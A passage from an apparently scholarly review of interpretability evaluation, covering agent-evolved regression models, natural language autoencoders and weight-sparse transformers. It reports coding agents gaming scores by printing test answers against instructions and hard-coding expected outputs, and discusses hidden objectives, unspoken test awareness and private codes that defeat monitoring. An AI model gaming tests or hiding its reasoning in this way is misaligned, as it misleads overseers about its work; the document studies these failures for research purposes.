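Barez and colleagues describe the opposing view, ambitious interpretability, whose supporters think only a complete account of a model can rule out hidden failures. The supporters are right that success on a proxy task can't show that a model has no hidden objective. But a complete account is still far out of reach, and researchers who pursue one also need a way to tell whether they are making progress.

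### Useful explanations and faithful ones

An explanation or tool can help people without describing the model faithfully. Jacovi and Goldberg's invented highlights improved users' decisions although all of them were false. The question-mark feature was useful because it revealed something about the data. Smith and colleagues note that researchers could use an SAE on one model to check data intended for another. The SAE would help even though it contained no information about the second model.

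A faithful explanation can also fail to help. In the apartment study, the visible eight-property model showed exactly and completely how it made its predictions. Yet in the first two experiments, people who saw it were worse than the other groups at guessing its predictions and at estimating prices themselves. If eight properties can be too many for someone making a quick estimate, a complete account of a network with billions of parameters won't help unless someone finds a way to shorten it.

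Whether an explanation helps also depends on who is reading it and why. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the visible amounts to design their experiments. They saw that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, so they knew which apartments would expose the mistake. The same information hampered participants, but the researchers had more time and were looking for faults. A safety auditor is in a similar position to the researchers, so a disappointing result with members of the public doesn't show that an explanation would be useless in an audit.

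An explanation's helpfulness is better evidence of its faithfulness when a plausible but false explanation would have helped less. Suppose a loan model relies on applicants' postcodes. One explanation correctly attributes its decisions to postcodes, while a convincing but false one attributes them to income. Only cases where the two explanations lead to different predictions, such as wealthy applicants from poor areas, can separate them. Researchers should give each explanation to a different group and ask both groups to predict the model's decisions in such cases. If both groups do equally well, their success isn't evidence that either explanation is true.

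## Searching for models that score well

When a language model replaces the human reader, researchers can test explanations thousands of times. This lets them search for new models that score well, as well as measure existing ones. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to search for regression models, which predict a number, such as the price of a house, from the columns of a table.

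The agents worked in a loop known as autoresearch. Each agent started with one file of Python code that defined a model. The agent changed the code, measured the new model's accuracy and interpretability, recorded both and tried another idea. Nine runs with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex produced 467 working models. Every model had a predictor, the function that computes its predictions, and a display, its printed text description.

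### How the score works

Each interpretability test starts with artificial data from a known formula, such as $y = 3x_0 + 2x_1$ plus some noise, with a third column $x_2$ that has no effect. The software fits the model to this data and prints the display. In the paper's example, ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear equation, prints

$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$$

GPT-4o gets this text and a question, such as what the model predicts when $x_0$ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. It can't run the model, so it has to work out 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97 from the text. An answer passes if it is close enough, and the score is the share of tests passed.

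Singh and colleagues wrote 200 tests, which involve predicting outputs, identifying which columns matter, determining how a change in one input affects the output, finding an input that would produce a given output, and locating thresholds. The agents used 43 of the tests during the search, and the researchers kept the other 157 for use after it. The tests varied widely in difficulty. Across all the models, GPT-4o named the most important column 97% of the time, but it predicted the output correctly just 23% of the time when only three of 15 columns had an effect.

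In the ridge example, GPT-4o failed to find the input that would produce a given output, even though the equation contained everything it needed. The score therefore depends on both what the text contains and how easily one particular judge can use it.

The software also grades some test answers against the fitted predictor and others against the formula that generated the data. A display can pass the second kind of test by describing the data well, even if the predictor does something else.

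### More accurate models with readable displays

Singh and colleagues measured accuracy by ranking all the models on their error in each of 65 datasets, then averaging the ranks and scaling them so that lower is better. The most accurate existing model, a neural network called TabPFN, had a rank of 0.16 but an interpretability score of 0.17 on the held-out tests. One evolved model, HingeEBM, was nearly as accurate, with a rank of 0.19, and had an interpretability score of 0.71.

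Ordinary linear regression already scored 0.69, so the improvement over the most readable existing models was almost entirely in accuracy. Those models had accuracy ranks between 0.60 and 0.82. Ranks don't show how large the differences in error were, but the ordering seems fairly robust, since the ranks of 41 models on 16 new datasets had a correlation of 0.78 with their original ranks.

The interpretability scores depended more on the judge. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.83, but TabPFN fell to about 0 and HingeEBM scored 0.50. The paper is inconsistent about which tests it used here, so the 0.50 may not be directly comparable with the 0.71. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the display lacked the information needed, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly. In another search with GPT-5.4 as the judge throughout, the best models scored 0.71 to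 0.73, only slightly above the 0.69 for linear regression.

Guessing can be a much bigger problem on other tasks. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language-model judges to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a judge that always chose the true category would score 0.5. With only a description of the task and the category names, judges scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations added little to these scores. Guessing is harder with invented numerical data, because a judge can't work out from background knowledge that a coefficient is 2.98. Running the tests with an empty display would show how much guessing remains.

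### Helping agents analyse data

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the evolved models were useful. They put ten of the models into a software package, gave it to four data-analysis agents and compared the results with those from standard tools. The tasks came from *BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from real research questions, such as whether referees give more red cards to footballers with darker skin. Expert analysts supplied the reference answers.

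| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

GPT-4o assigned these grades by comparing each analysis with the experts' and rating its correctness, completeness and clarity from 1 to 10. Gu and colleagues had instead scored agents by matching their individual decisions, such as the choice of variables, to those the experts considered justified. GPT-4o was also the judge in most of the searches, so a presentation style that it rates highly could have raised scores both in those searches and in this evaluation.

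Two control conditions used the same prompt but pointed the agent to an existing package of interpretable models, either imodels or interpretML. The two Copilot agents' grades changed by −2.4% to +3.4%, and Codex's rose by just under 3%. Just pointing an agent to such a package therefore doesn't explain the gains.

The controls don't show which part of the new package helped. On a question about mortgage lending, Copilot with Gemini improved from 4.6 to 8.6, and Singh and colleagues credit the coefficients in HingeEBM's display, which showed a small effect of gender. But linear regression has coefficients too, and the agents already had access to it. Testing a package with only linear regression, but the same display style and instructions, would show how much the evolved predictors contributed.

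A good grade also doesn't show that the agent can tell a real effect from noise. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026), which Singh co-wrote, tested whether Codex's conclusions held up when the analysis was perturbed. In 6 of 11 datasets, the evidence didn't properly support a positive conclusion, even though a single run could produce one.

### Recited answers

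Some evolved models scored high on the 43 development tests but much lower on the 157 held-out ones. Singh and colleagues inspected these models and found that many of them printed answers to the development tests in their displays, so GPT-4o could pass by copying the answers. The agents' instructions prohibited printing test answers. The clearest cases came from Codex at its highest reasoning setting.

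Text that gives away the answers can raise any score based on a reader's answers. For example, Poché and colleagues replaced their classifiers' category names, such as "surgeon", with labels such as "Class_0" to stop judges from relying on the names. An explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label then outscored all the real concept-based explanations, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

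Singh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between development and held-out scores across 228 models, and they take this as a sign that most models generalised. They had first excluded the models whose scores dropped sharply, and removing cases where two scores disagree automatically raises the correlation. If the scores were unrelated and each was spread evenly between 0 and 1, discarding every model whose held-out score was more than 0.2 below its development score would leave a correlation of about 0.43. That would remove a third of the models, and the real exclusion may have been much smaller, but the correlation across all the models would be better evidence. The high held-out scores of models such as HingeEBM are also more convincing than the 0.65, since those models can't be reproducing memorised answers to tests that the agents never saw.

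Coding agents also recited answers in an unrelated project. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, had agents write software to identify Quran verses in speech transcripts. At first, the agents could see the data they were scored on, and reports on failed cases included the expected answers. Codex wrote between 19 and 41 specific verse numbers into each of its three final programs, while Claude Code wrote none. The researchers then held back part of the data, told the agents about it, removed the expected answers from the reports and isolated the runs from each other. Codex's programs contained no verse numbers after these four changes, but the study can't show which of them mattered.

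Singh and colleagues similarly suggest letting agents run the tests without seeing the questions or expected answers. This should make recitation much harder, but an agent could still write a display that is simpler than its predictor, because that doesn't require knowing the answers.

### Displays that are simpler than their predictors

Singh and colleagues examined ten models closely. In eight of them, including HingeEBM, the agents had tuned the display separately from the predictor. HingeEBM first fits a function made of straight segments that can change slope at points called hinges. If the errors still contain enough of a pattern, it trains a second, more complex model to correct them. The display leaves out the second model and reduces the first to a single straight line. It prints this line under the heading "Ridge Regression", although HingeEBM uses a different method.

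The paper shows HingeEBM's display for artificial data in which the effect of $x_2$ has a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above it. The display gives a single slope of 1.54. This is the slope for positive values, though Singh and colleagues describe it as an approximate average. When $x_2$ is −2 and the other inputs are 0, the formula behind the data gives −0.6, while the display gives about −3.2.

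Other runs independently produced the same trick. One model displays a linear equation but adds a hidden correction from 100 decision trees to its predictions. The search rewards this design because the accuracy score depends only on the predictor, while a short display is easier for the judge to use. Tests graded against the predictor penalise a mismatch between it and the display, but they use artificial data, which is often so simple that a hidden correction changes the predictions little. The correction may matter much more on real data.

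The interpretability score doesn't separate such models from fully transparent ones. A decision tree with four leaves, small enough to print in full, also scored 0.71. HingeEBM is far more accurate, with an accuracy rank of 0.19 compared with the tree's 0.59 (lower is better), but its display doesn't show everything that makes it accurate.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued against pairing a complex model with a separate, simpler explanation, and recommended models that people can read directly. Singh and colleagues searched for such models, but their search often produced a complex model paired with a separate, simpler explanation.

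### Honest summaries and misleading ones

A constructed example shows how much a simple display can leave out. Suppose the predictor is

$$f(x) = x + 4\max(0,\,x-2)$$

and the display reads $y = 1.5x$. The last column of the table shows the line that HingeEBM's method would print for this predictor, $y = 5x - 8$, which is exact above the hinge at 2 and wrong below it.

| $x$ | Predictor | Display: $1.5x$ | HingeEBM's method: $5x-8$ |
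|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 17 | 7.5 | 17 |

Between 0 and 2.5, the display $1.5x$ is never off by more than 1. It is an honest summary if it states that range and error and the reader only needs a rough figure. But if it appears to be the whole model, it misleads the reader into expecting each extra unit of $x$ to add 1.5, when it adds 1 below the hinge and 5 above it. If $x$ were the dose of a drug and $y$ the predicted harm, the reader would miss the danger of a high dose.

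Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A display can also include a warning. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) proposes reporting how closely a straight line matches the change in prediction. SmartAdditive, one of the evolved models, has a partial safeguard. It prints a single slope for a column only if a straight line explains more than 90% of the variation in that column's effect, and otherwise prints a table of values.

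An obvious check is to measure how well the whole display matches the predictor. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, does this for linear approximations of a neural network, using the formula for explained variance with the network's predictions in place of activations. This score can also stay high despite large errors on rare inputs. In the constructed example, if $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 3, the display $1.5x$ scores 0.79. If 1% of the inputs are 5 instead, the score falls only to 0.72, although the display is off by 9.5 on those inputs. Eshbaugh found a similar problem in housing data, where the score was about 0.65 for areas with typical incomes but 0.29 for the poorest tenth.

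A display can also match a predictor closely and still leave out what makes the predictor accurate. On data about medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's linear approximation matched the network with a score of 0.92. But it explained only 67% of the variance in the actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the data. Researchers should therefore report how accurately the display predicts on its own. If HingeEBM's printed line did no better than linear regression, the model's rank of 0.19 would come from the parts that the reader can't see.

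The best way to tell an honest summary from a misleading one would be to question the judge about the inputs on which the display and the predictor differ most. The researchers would choose these inputs from real datasets, grade every answer against the predictor, and score "I can't tell from this text" above a wrong number. At $x = 5$, a judge who read only "$y = 1.5x$" would answer 7.5 and fail. A judge who also read that the line holds only up to 2.5 could decline to answer, and one who read the full formula could answer 17.

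The predictor must also run the same way it does when researchers measure its accuracy. The paper describes one evolved model as using a blend of complex models for "batch prediction" and a "single-row equation" for display. If such a model also used the simple equation for single predictions, a test with single inputs would find that the displayed equation matched the predictions perfectly, even though the blend had produced the accuracy score.

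## Training explanations to reconstruct activations

In the search by Singh and colleagues, agents changed the models, but the judge that read them stayed the same. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, instead consists of two language models trained together. The first describes an activation in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The accuracy of the rebuilt activation is both the score and the training signal.

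### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two altered copies of the model under study, which itself stays fixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run the model on some text and record the activation at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network. They insert this list of numbers into the prompt of the first copy, the verbaliser, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes four or five short snippets, under 500 tokens in total. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only these snippets and outputs a list of numbers. Training minimises

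$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\mathbf{h})}\left[\|\mathbf{h}-AR(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the text that the verbaliser $AV$ writes, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt to recover $\mathbf{h}$.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser's output is a string of words, so it needs reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that lead to the smallest reconstruction error more likely. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely, whether or not they are true.

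This formula doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the explanations became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at a random point and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" there. Claude never saw the activations, so its guesses mostly described the passage. Training both copies on these guesses brought explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the verbaliser's initial way of writing, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

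Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains why the company used reconstruction as the standard. Researchers can't check a description of an activation directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes, but they can check whether the rebuilt activation matches the original. The length limit also stops the verbaliser from copying out the training passages in full, since they are longer than 500 tokens, so it has to use its words on whatever best distinguishes one activation from another. Because the verbaliser starts out writing plain English, describing what the activation represents is a natural way to do that.

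### Evidence that the text is informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations on five tasks with known answers, such as working out a user's occupation from hints in a conversation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, although some gains were small. On one classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. The results show that training made the explanations more informative, but an NLA may not be needed to get this information, because a model reading the original text would probably do well on all five tasks.

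Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model doesn't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B an English essay and asked for the writer's native language. Then they asked again, giving it only NLA explanations of four to eight activations from the same essay. They repeated the test for bloggers' ages and books' historical periods. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate with the explanations than with the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so this advantage may disappear with more capable models.

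There is also evidence from outside Anthropic. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

### Audits and unspoken suspicion

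The auditing test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective, taken from the experiment by Marks and colleagues, to exploit known flaws in reward models. According to Anthropic, AI agents with an NLA discovered the objective 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The documents describing the flaws weren't in the NLA's training data either, so the agents couldn't have been using it to retrieve them.

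This improves on the earlier audits, in which success depended on the training data, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. The choice of layer also helped them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model flaws. NLAs trained at the usual place, two thirds of the way through, revealed individual quirks but not the idea that connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

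To look for unspoken awareness of being tested, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and used the NLA to explain the activation at each one. They flagged a response if a grading model found signs of such awareness in any of the explanations. This method flagged 26% of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, and under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those, none of the model's responses mentioned any suspicion of being tested.

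These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, they would flag 26% of responses with 50 explanations each and 70% with 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

They made two such comparisons. In the first, they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. In the second, they added or subtracted an activation direction associated with being tested. The measure changed as expected, except for some of the rewritten prompts, where it stayed the same.

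Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. The checks therefore don't show that the model believes it is being tested. Some flagged explanations, such as one that described a "swebench task format", fit this weaker reading. Even so, a model recognising a benchmark is a useful warning sign, because it could behave differently on anything it recognises.

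### False claims in the explanations

NLA explanations contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. About 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a passage's theme were correct, but only 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of those about other details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for themes, to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, and to confirm anything important by another method.

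They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, though the results were noisy. Yet the share of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, which should gradually favour true claims if they help more. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that standard training made explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

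Šekrst and Geld think the deletion results show what the reconstructor responds to. Deleting a false claim related to the passage harmed the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated false claim. This difference would be expected if the score measures closeness to the original activation, but not if it measured truth, since both claims are false.

In their example, the explanation is that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The claim about words may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the claim about the model's decision, which a safety researcher wants to know about, could be wrong without affecting the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested only claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what the model is doing are much harder to check, especially when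 they concern a hidden objective that nobody deliberately put there.

Explanations can become less useful as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several scores over 500 training steps, and all of them rose in the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but explanations became worse at revealing a book's historical period and the method the model was using to solve a maths problem. Training may remove information that would help an auditor and add information that does more to reduce the reconstruction error.

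### Starting from false statements

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites as evidence an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that shows how little reconstruction depends on true statements. The experiment compared two NLAs that differed only in their warm start. Claude guessed as usual for one, but for the other it wrote statements that were related to the passage but false. Another Claude model later judged what share of each NLA's statements were plausible, meaning true of the passage.

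| | Usual guesses | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Explained variance at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but 99.3% of the second NLA's statements were still implausible. The first NLA became less plausible as its reconstruction improved. Both were much less accurate than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, and the experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so the percentages may differ for larger models.

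A few true words may have carried much of the information. Even when Claude was supposed to write only false statements, it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. In a side experiment, an NLA reached an explained variance of 0.67 when its warm start used only the last paragraph of each guess, which describes the end of the passage. Alternatively, the false statements may have varied with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn.

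Training does remove text that carries no information. In a companion test, every guess ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", and the verbaliser stopped writing it within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. A sentence that is the same in every explanation can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, but a false statement can if it changes with the activation.

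### Rewarding accuracy

A researcher working alone on an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B found that reconstruction can depend heavily on false details. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the NLA's explanations had no support in the text. Replacing all of these details with others of the same kind, such as one company with another, lowered explained variance by 0.219 on average. When the researcher kept the details and rewrote the topics and style instead, it fell by only 0.072.

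Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, seems to have found the opposite. Dingeto audited 1,517 specific claims made by a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing a single claim with a false alternative made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This figure is a lower bound, because the method often misses information that is present. The two results may be compatible. Explanations are repetitive, so one wrong name may make little difference, while changing every name at once changes the reconstruction a lot.

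The researcher who worked on Qwen 3.6-27B then added a reward for factual accuracy, equal to the share of names and numbers in the explanation that also appear in the source text. If an explanation mentions "Jake" and "17" but only "Jake" is in the text, the reward is 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, the average reward rose from 0.12 to 0.42 without making reconstruction worse, as explained variance barely changed (from 0.413 to 0.419).

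This was one author's work on one model, and the improvement is partly in the quantity that training rewarded. A panel of ten language models also preferred the new explanations 84% of the time, which is somewhat more independent evidence. But the reward depends only on whether a name appears, so a false sentence about Jake would still earn the full reward, as would a false claim about the model's intentions that mentioned no one else.

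Bazzani and Mossing avoided the first of these problems by using a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Fifty steps of training with this reward at the end made checkable claims substantially more accurate. The explanations became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations, but were otherwise little worse. Using the same reward throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges.

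*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction* changes the reconstruction task instead. Suppose one explanation narrows a number in the activation to either −1 or 1, and another only places it somewhere between −1.73 and 1.73. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so the usual reward is the same for both, even though the first is more specific. The paper's method, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to model all the activations that fit an explanation. On three families of models, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

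### Private codes

Two models that train together can also develop a code in which words have the wrong meanings. Suppose the verbaliser writes "Rome" for activations about Paris and "Paris" for activations about Rome. The reconstructor learns from these texts to map "Rome" back to the Paris activation, so reconstruction is perfect even though every explanation is false.

Such a code could start by accident. If the verbaliser writes "Rome" for Paris often enough early in training, the reconstructor learns to decode "Rome" as Paris, and writing "Rome" then earns a higher reward than writing "Paris". The warm start makes this less likely because both models begin with ordinary English. A penalty for unusual writing gives little protection, since "Rome" is as fluent as "Paris".

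Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can detect a code of this kind. Let $\sigma$ be any rule that swaps texts for other texts one-to-one. If the verbaliser applies the rule to everything it writes and the reconstructor reverses it, then

$$(AR\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ AV) = AR\circ AV$$

The reconstructed activations are unchanged, so the score stays the same however misleading the text has become. The proof shows that such codes can achieve high scores, but not how often they arise in training.

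Dingeto looked for coded words in small artificial settings, where templates generated the text and the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's explanations. Reliance on the coded words fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Reliance on true claims survived, which would not have happened if the new reconstructor were simply worse.

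Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes based on exact wording or word order. But the Paris–Rome code would still work after all three changes, because they preserve the false meaning.

Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors of two published NLAs, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B, and used them to pick the true account of a conversation from altered versions. Qwen's explanations worked no better with their own reconstructor than with Gemma's. Gemma's explanations worked better with their own, but the result reversed when Denamganaï paraphrased the true accounts, so the evidence for a private code in Gemma's NLA is rather uncertain.

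### Testing what reconstruction leaves open

If explained variance is above zero on new activations, the text contains information about them, because without it the reconstructor could do no better than predicting the average activation. Reconstruction can show only this, so to show that the text is true when read as English, researchers need tests with a reader who didn't train with the verbaliser.

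Denamganaï ran such a test with a language model as the reader, which had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set where the other accounts had one or two claims changed, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark". The baseline was the reader's score when given an explanation from a different conversation. An explanation from the correct conversation closed only 12% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score for Qwen, and about 25% for Gemma. Reading the conversation itself closed more than 90%. The reader was much better at using an explanation to recognise which of several conversations it came from.

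The verbaliser may not be the cause of all of this, since a single activation might not contain such details. To address that problem, a second test by Denamganaï put hints in multiple-choice questions and asked whether the hint had caused the model's answer. Rerunning the question without the hint could show whether it had. A simple classifier trained to detect this information found it in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint and readers recovered little of the information from them.

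Researchers can test whether an explanation's words have their ordinary meanings by intervening on the model. They change a claim in the explanation, run both versions through the reconstructor and add the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. Under the Paris–Rome code, changing "Rome" to "Paris" would push the model towards Rome, when a reader would expect it to push the model towards Paris.

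Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet. The explanation suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, and changed related words to match, the model ended on "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made the model more likely to write it. In another experiment, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in an explanation about even numbers, and the model wrote odd numbers more often. This is better evidence that the words meant what they appeared to mean, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers.

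Šekrst and Geld accept that the second experiment shows a causal connection, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. It could instead represent the instructions, or be a tendency towards a particular output. To decide between these interpretations, researchers would need a case where the interpretations predict different behaviour. For example, they could make the same edit in a new task where the reward still depends on even numbers but the model has to choose between two words. The edit should affect that choice if the state is a belief about the reward, but not if it is only a tendency to write odd numbers.

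## Training a network to be readable

Natural language autoencoders describe a model without changing it. Researchers can also change the model so that its neurons, connections or written reasoning are easier to follow. But the readable parts may then no longer carry the information that matters, and two early attempts show how this can happen.

### Two early attempts

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make more neurons in a language model stand for a single concept. They changed the activation function, the step that turns a neuron's input into its output, to

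$$\text{SoLU}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x}\odot\text{softmax}(\mathbf{x})$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The softmax gives each neuron a share, and the largest inputs get most of the total. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A concept therefore has a strong effect only if the network concentrates it in a few neurons.

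In blinded tests, the share of neurons for which people could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. Used alone, the new function lowered a model's performance to about that of an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller. Adding an extra LayerNorm, a step that rescales each list of activations to a standard size, restored the lost performance. But Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that it did so partly by allowing concepts to mix again.

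For example, suppose a layer has four neurons, and one concept has the input (4, 0, 0, 0) while another is spread across all four as (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU turns these into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), so the second looks negligible. LayerNorm then subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) and (1, −1, 1, −1), so the next layer receives both concepts at full strength.

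The researchers inspected activations before the LayerNorm, where the first neuron in the example is more than eight times as active on the first concept as on the second and seems specialised. After the LayerNorm, the ratio is only 1.7. Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU might make some features even harder to interpret, but still considered it a net gain because people understood more neurons. That judgement is reasonable for exploratory research, but a safety auditor would also need to know what the small activations contain, which the 60% figure doesn't measure.

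*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) concludes that SoLU moved the mixing elsewhere rather than eliminating it, and presents SAEs as a promising alternative. Barez and colleagues take the result as a reason to constrain the whole network instead of single layers. Other researchers still redesign individual layers. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) builds units that combine their inputs by explicit logical rules, but the inputs still mix concepts in all but a small subset of units.

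Concept bottleneck models are stricter. The network first predicts concepts that people have named, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. This design should let anyone read the reasons for an answer, but researchers found that the predictions also carried unnamed information, a problem known as concept leakage.

Suppose the network gives "black wings" a probability of 0.98 for crows and 0.94 for ravens. Both predictions are right, so the concept passes a test of accuracy. But the final stage can learn that 0.98 means crow, while a reader sees only that the bird has black wings. Rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 removes this signal but may reduce accuracy. Later designs have used these yes-or-no concepts, or added a separate channel for information that the named concepts don't cover. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward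 Layer* describes a related method, codebook features, which forces a network's internal state into a small set of discrete codes.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights throughout the network, which set the strength of its connections, to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. The share they kept fell during training from 100% to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activations so that only about a quarter were nonzero.

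A neuron with few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons. Training still rewards only accurate predictions. Unlike the evolved regression models, these networks have no separate display that could be simpler than the predictor.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks to measure interpretability. In each one, the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to end a string. For each task, an automatic procedure searches for the smallest circuit that keeps the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right choice. The procedure removes a part, such as a neuron, by freezing it at its average activation over the training data, so that it no longer responds to the input. The score is the number of connections left in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

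Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. A dense model is an ordinary one, with few zero weights. Some of this difference may come from how the score counts connections. The procedure removes neurons and other parts but not individual connections, so every nonzero weight between the remaining parts counts. In a dense model, ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 connections, even if most are too weak to matter. In a sparse model, the same parts might have 15. A person has less to trace in the sparse circuit, but the dense model doesn't necessarily use 16 times as many parts.

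Gao and colleagues also tested whether each circuit is sufficient and necessary for its task. The model still performed the task when they froze everything outside the circuit, but performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit, so the circuit is both. These tests are much stronger than an explanation score, but they aren't conclusive. A circuit that can do a task alone may behave differently when the rest of the network is running. Freezing parts that many behaviours share would also damage almost any task, so it would help to show that the model can still do unrelated tasks when the circuit is frozen. Gao and colleagues think full confidence would require a version of causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs that are equivalent under the explanation and checks that the output stays the same.

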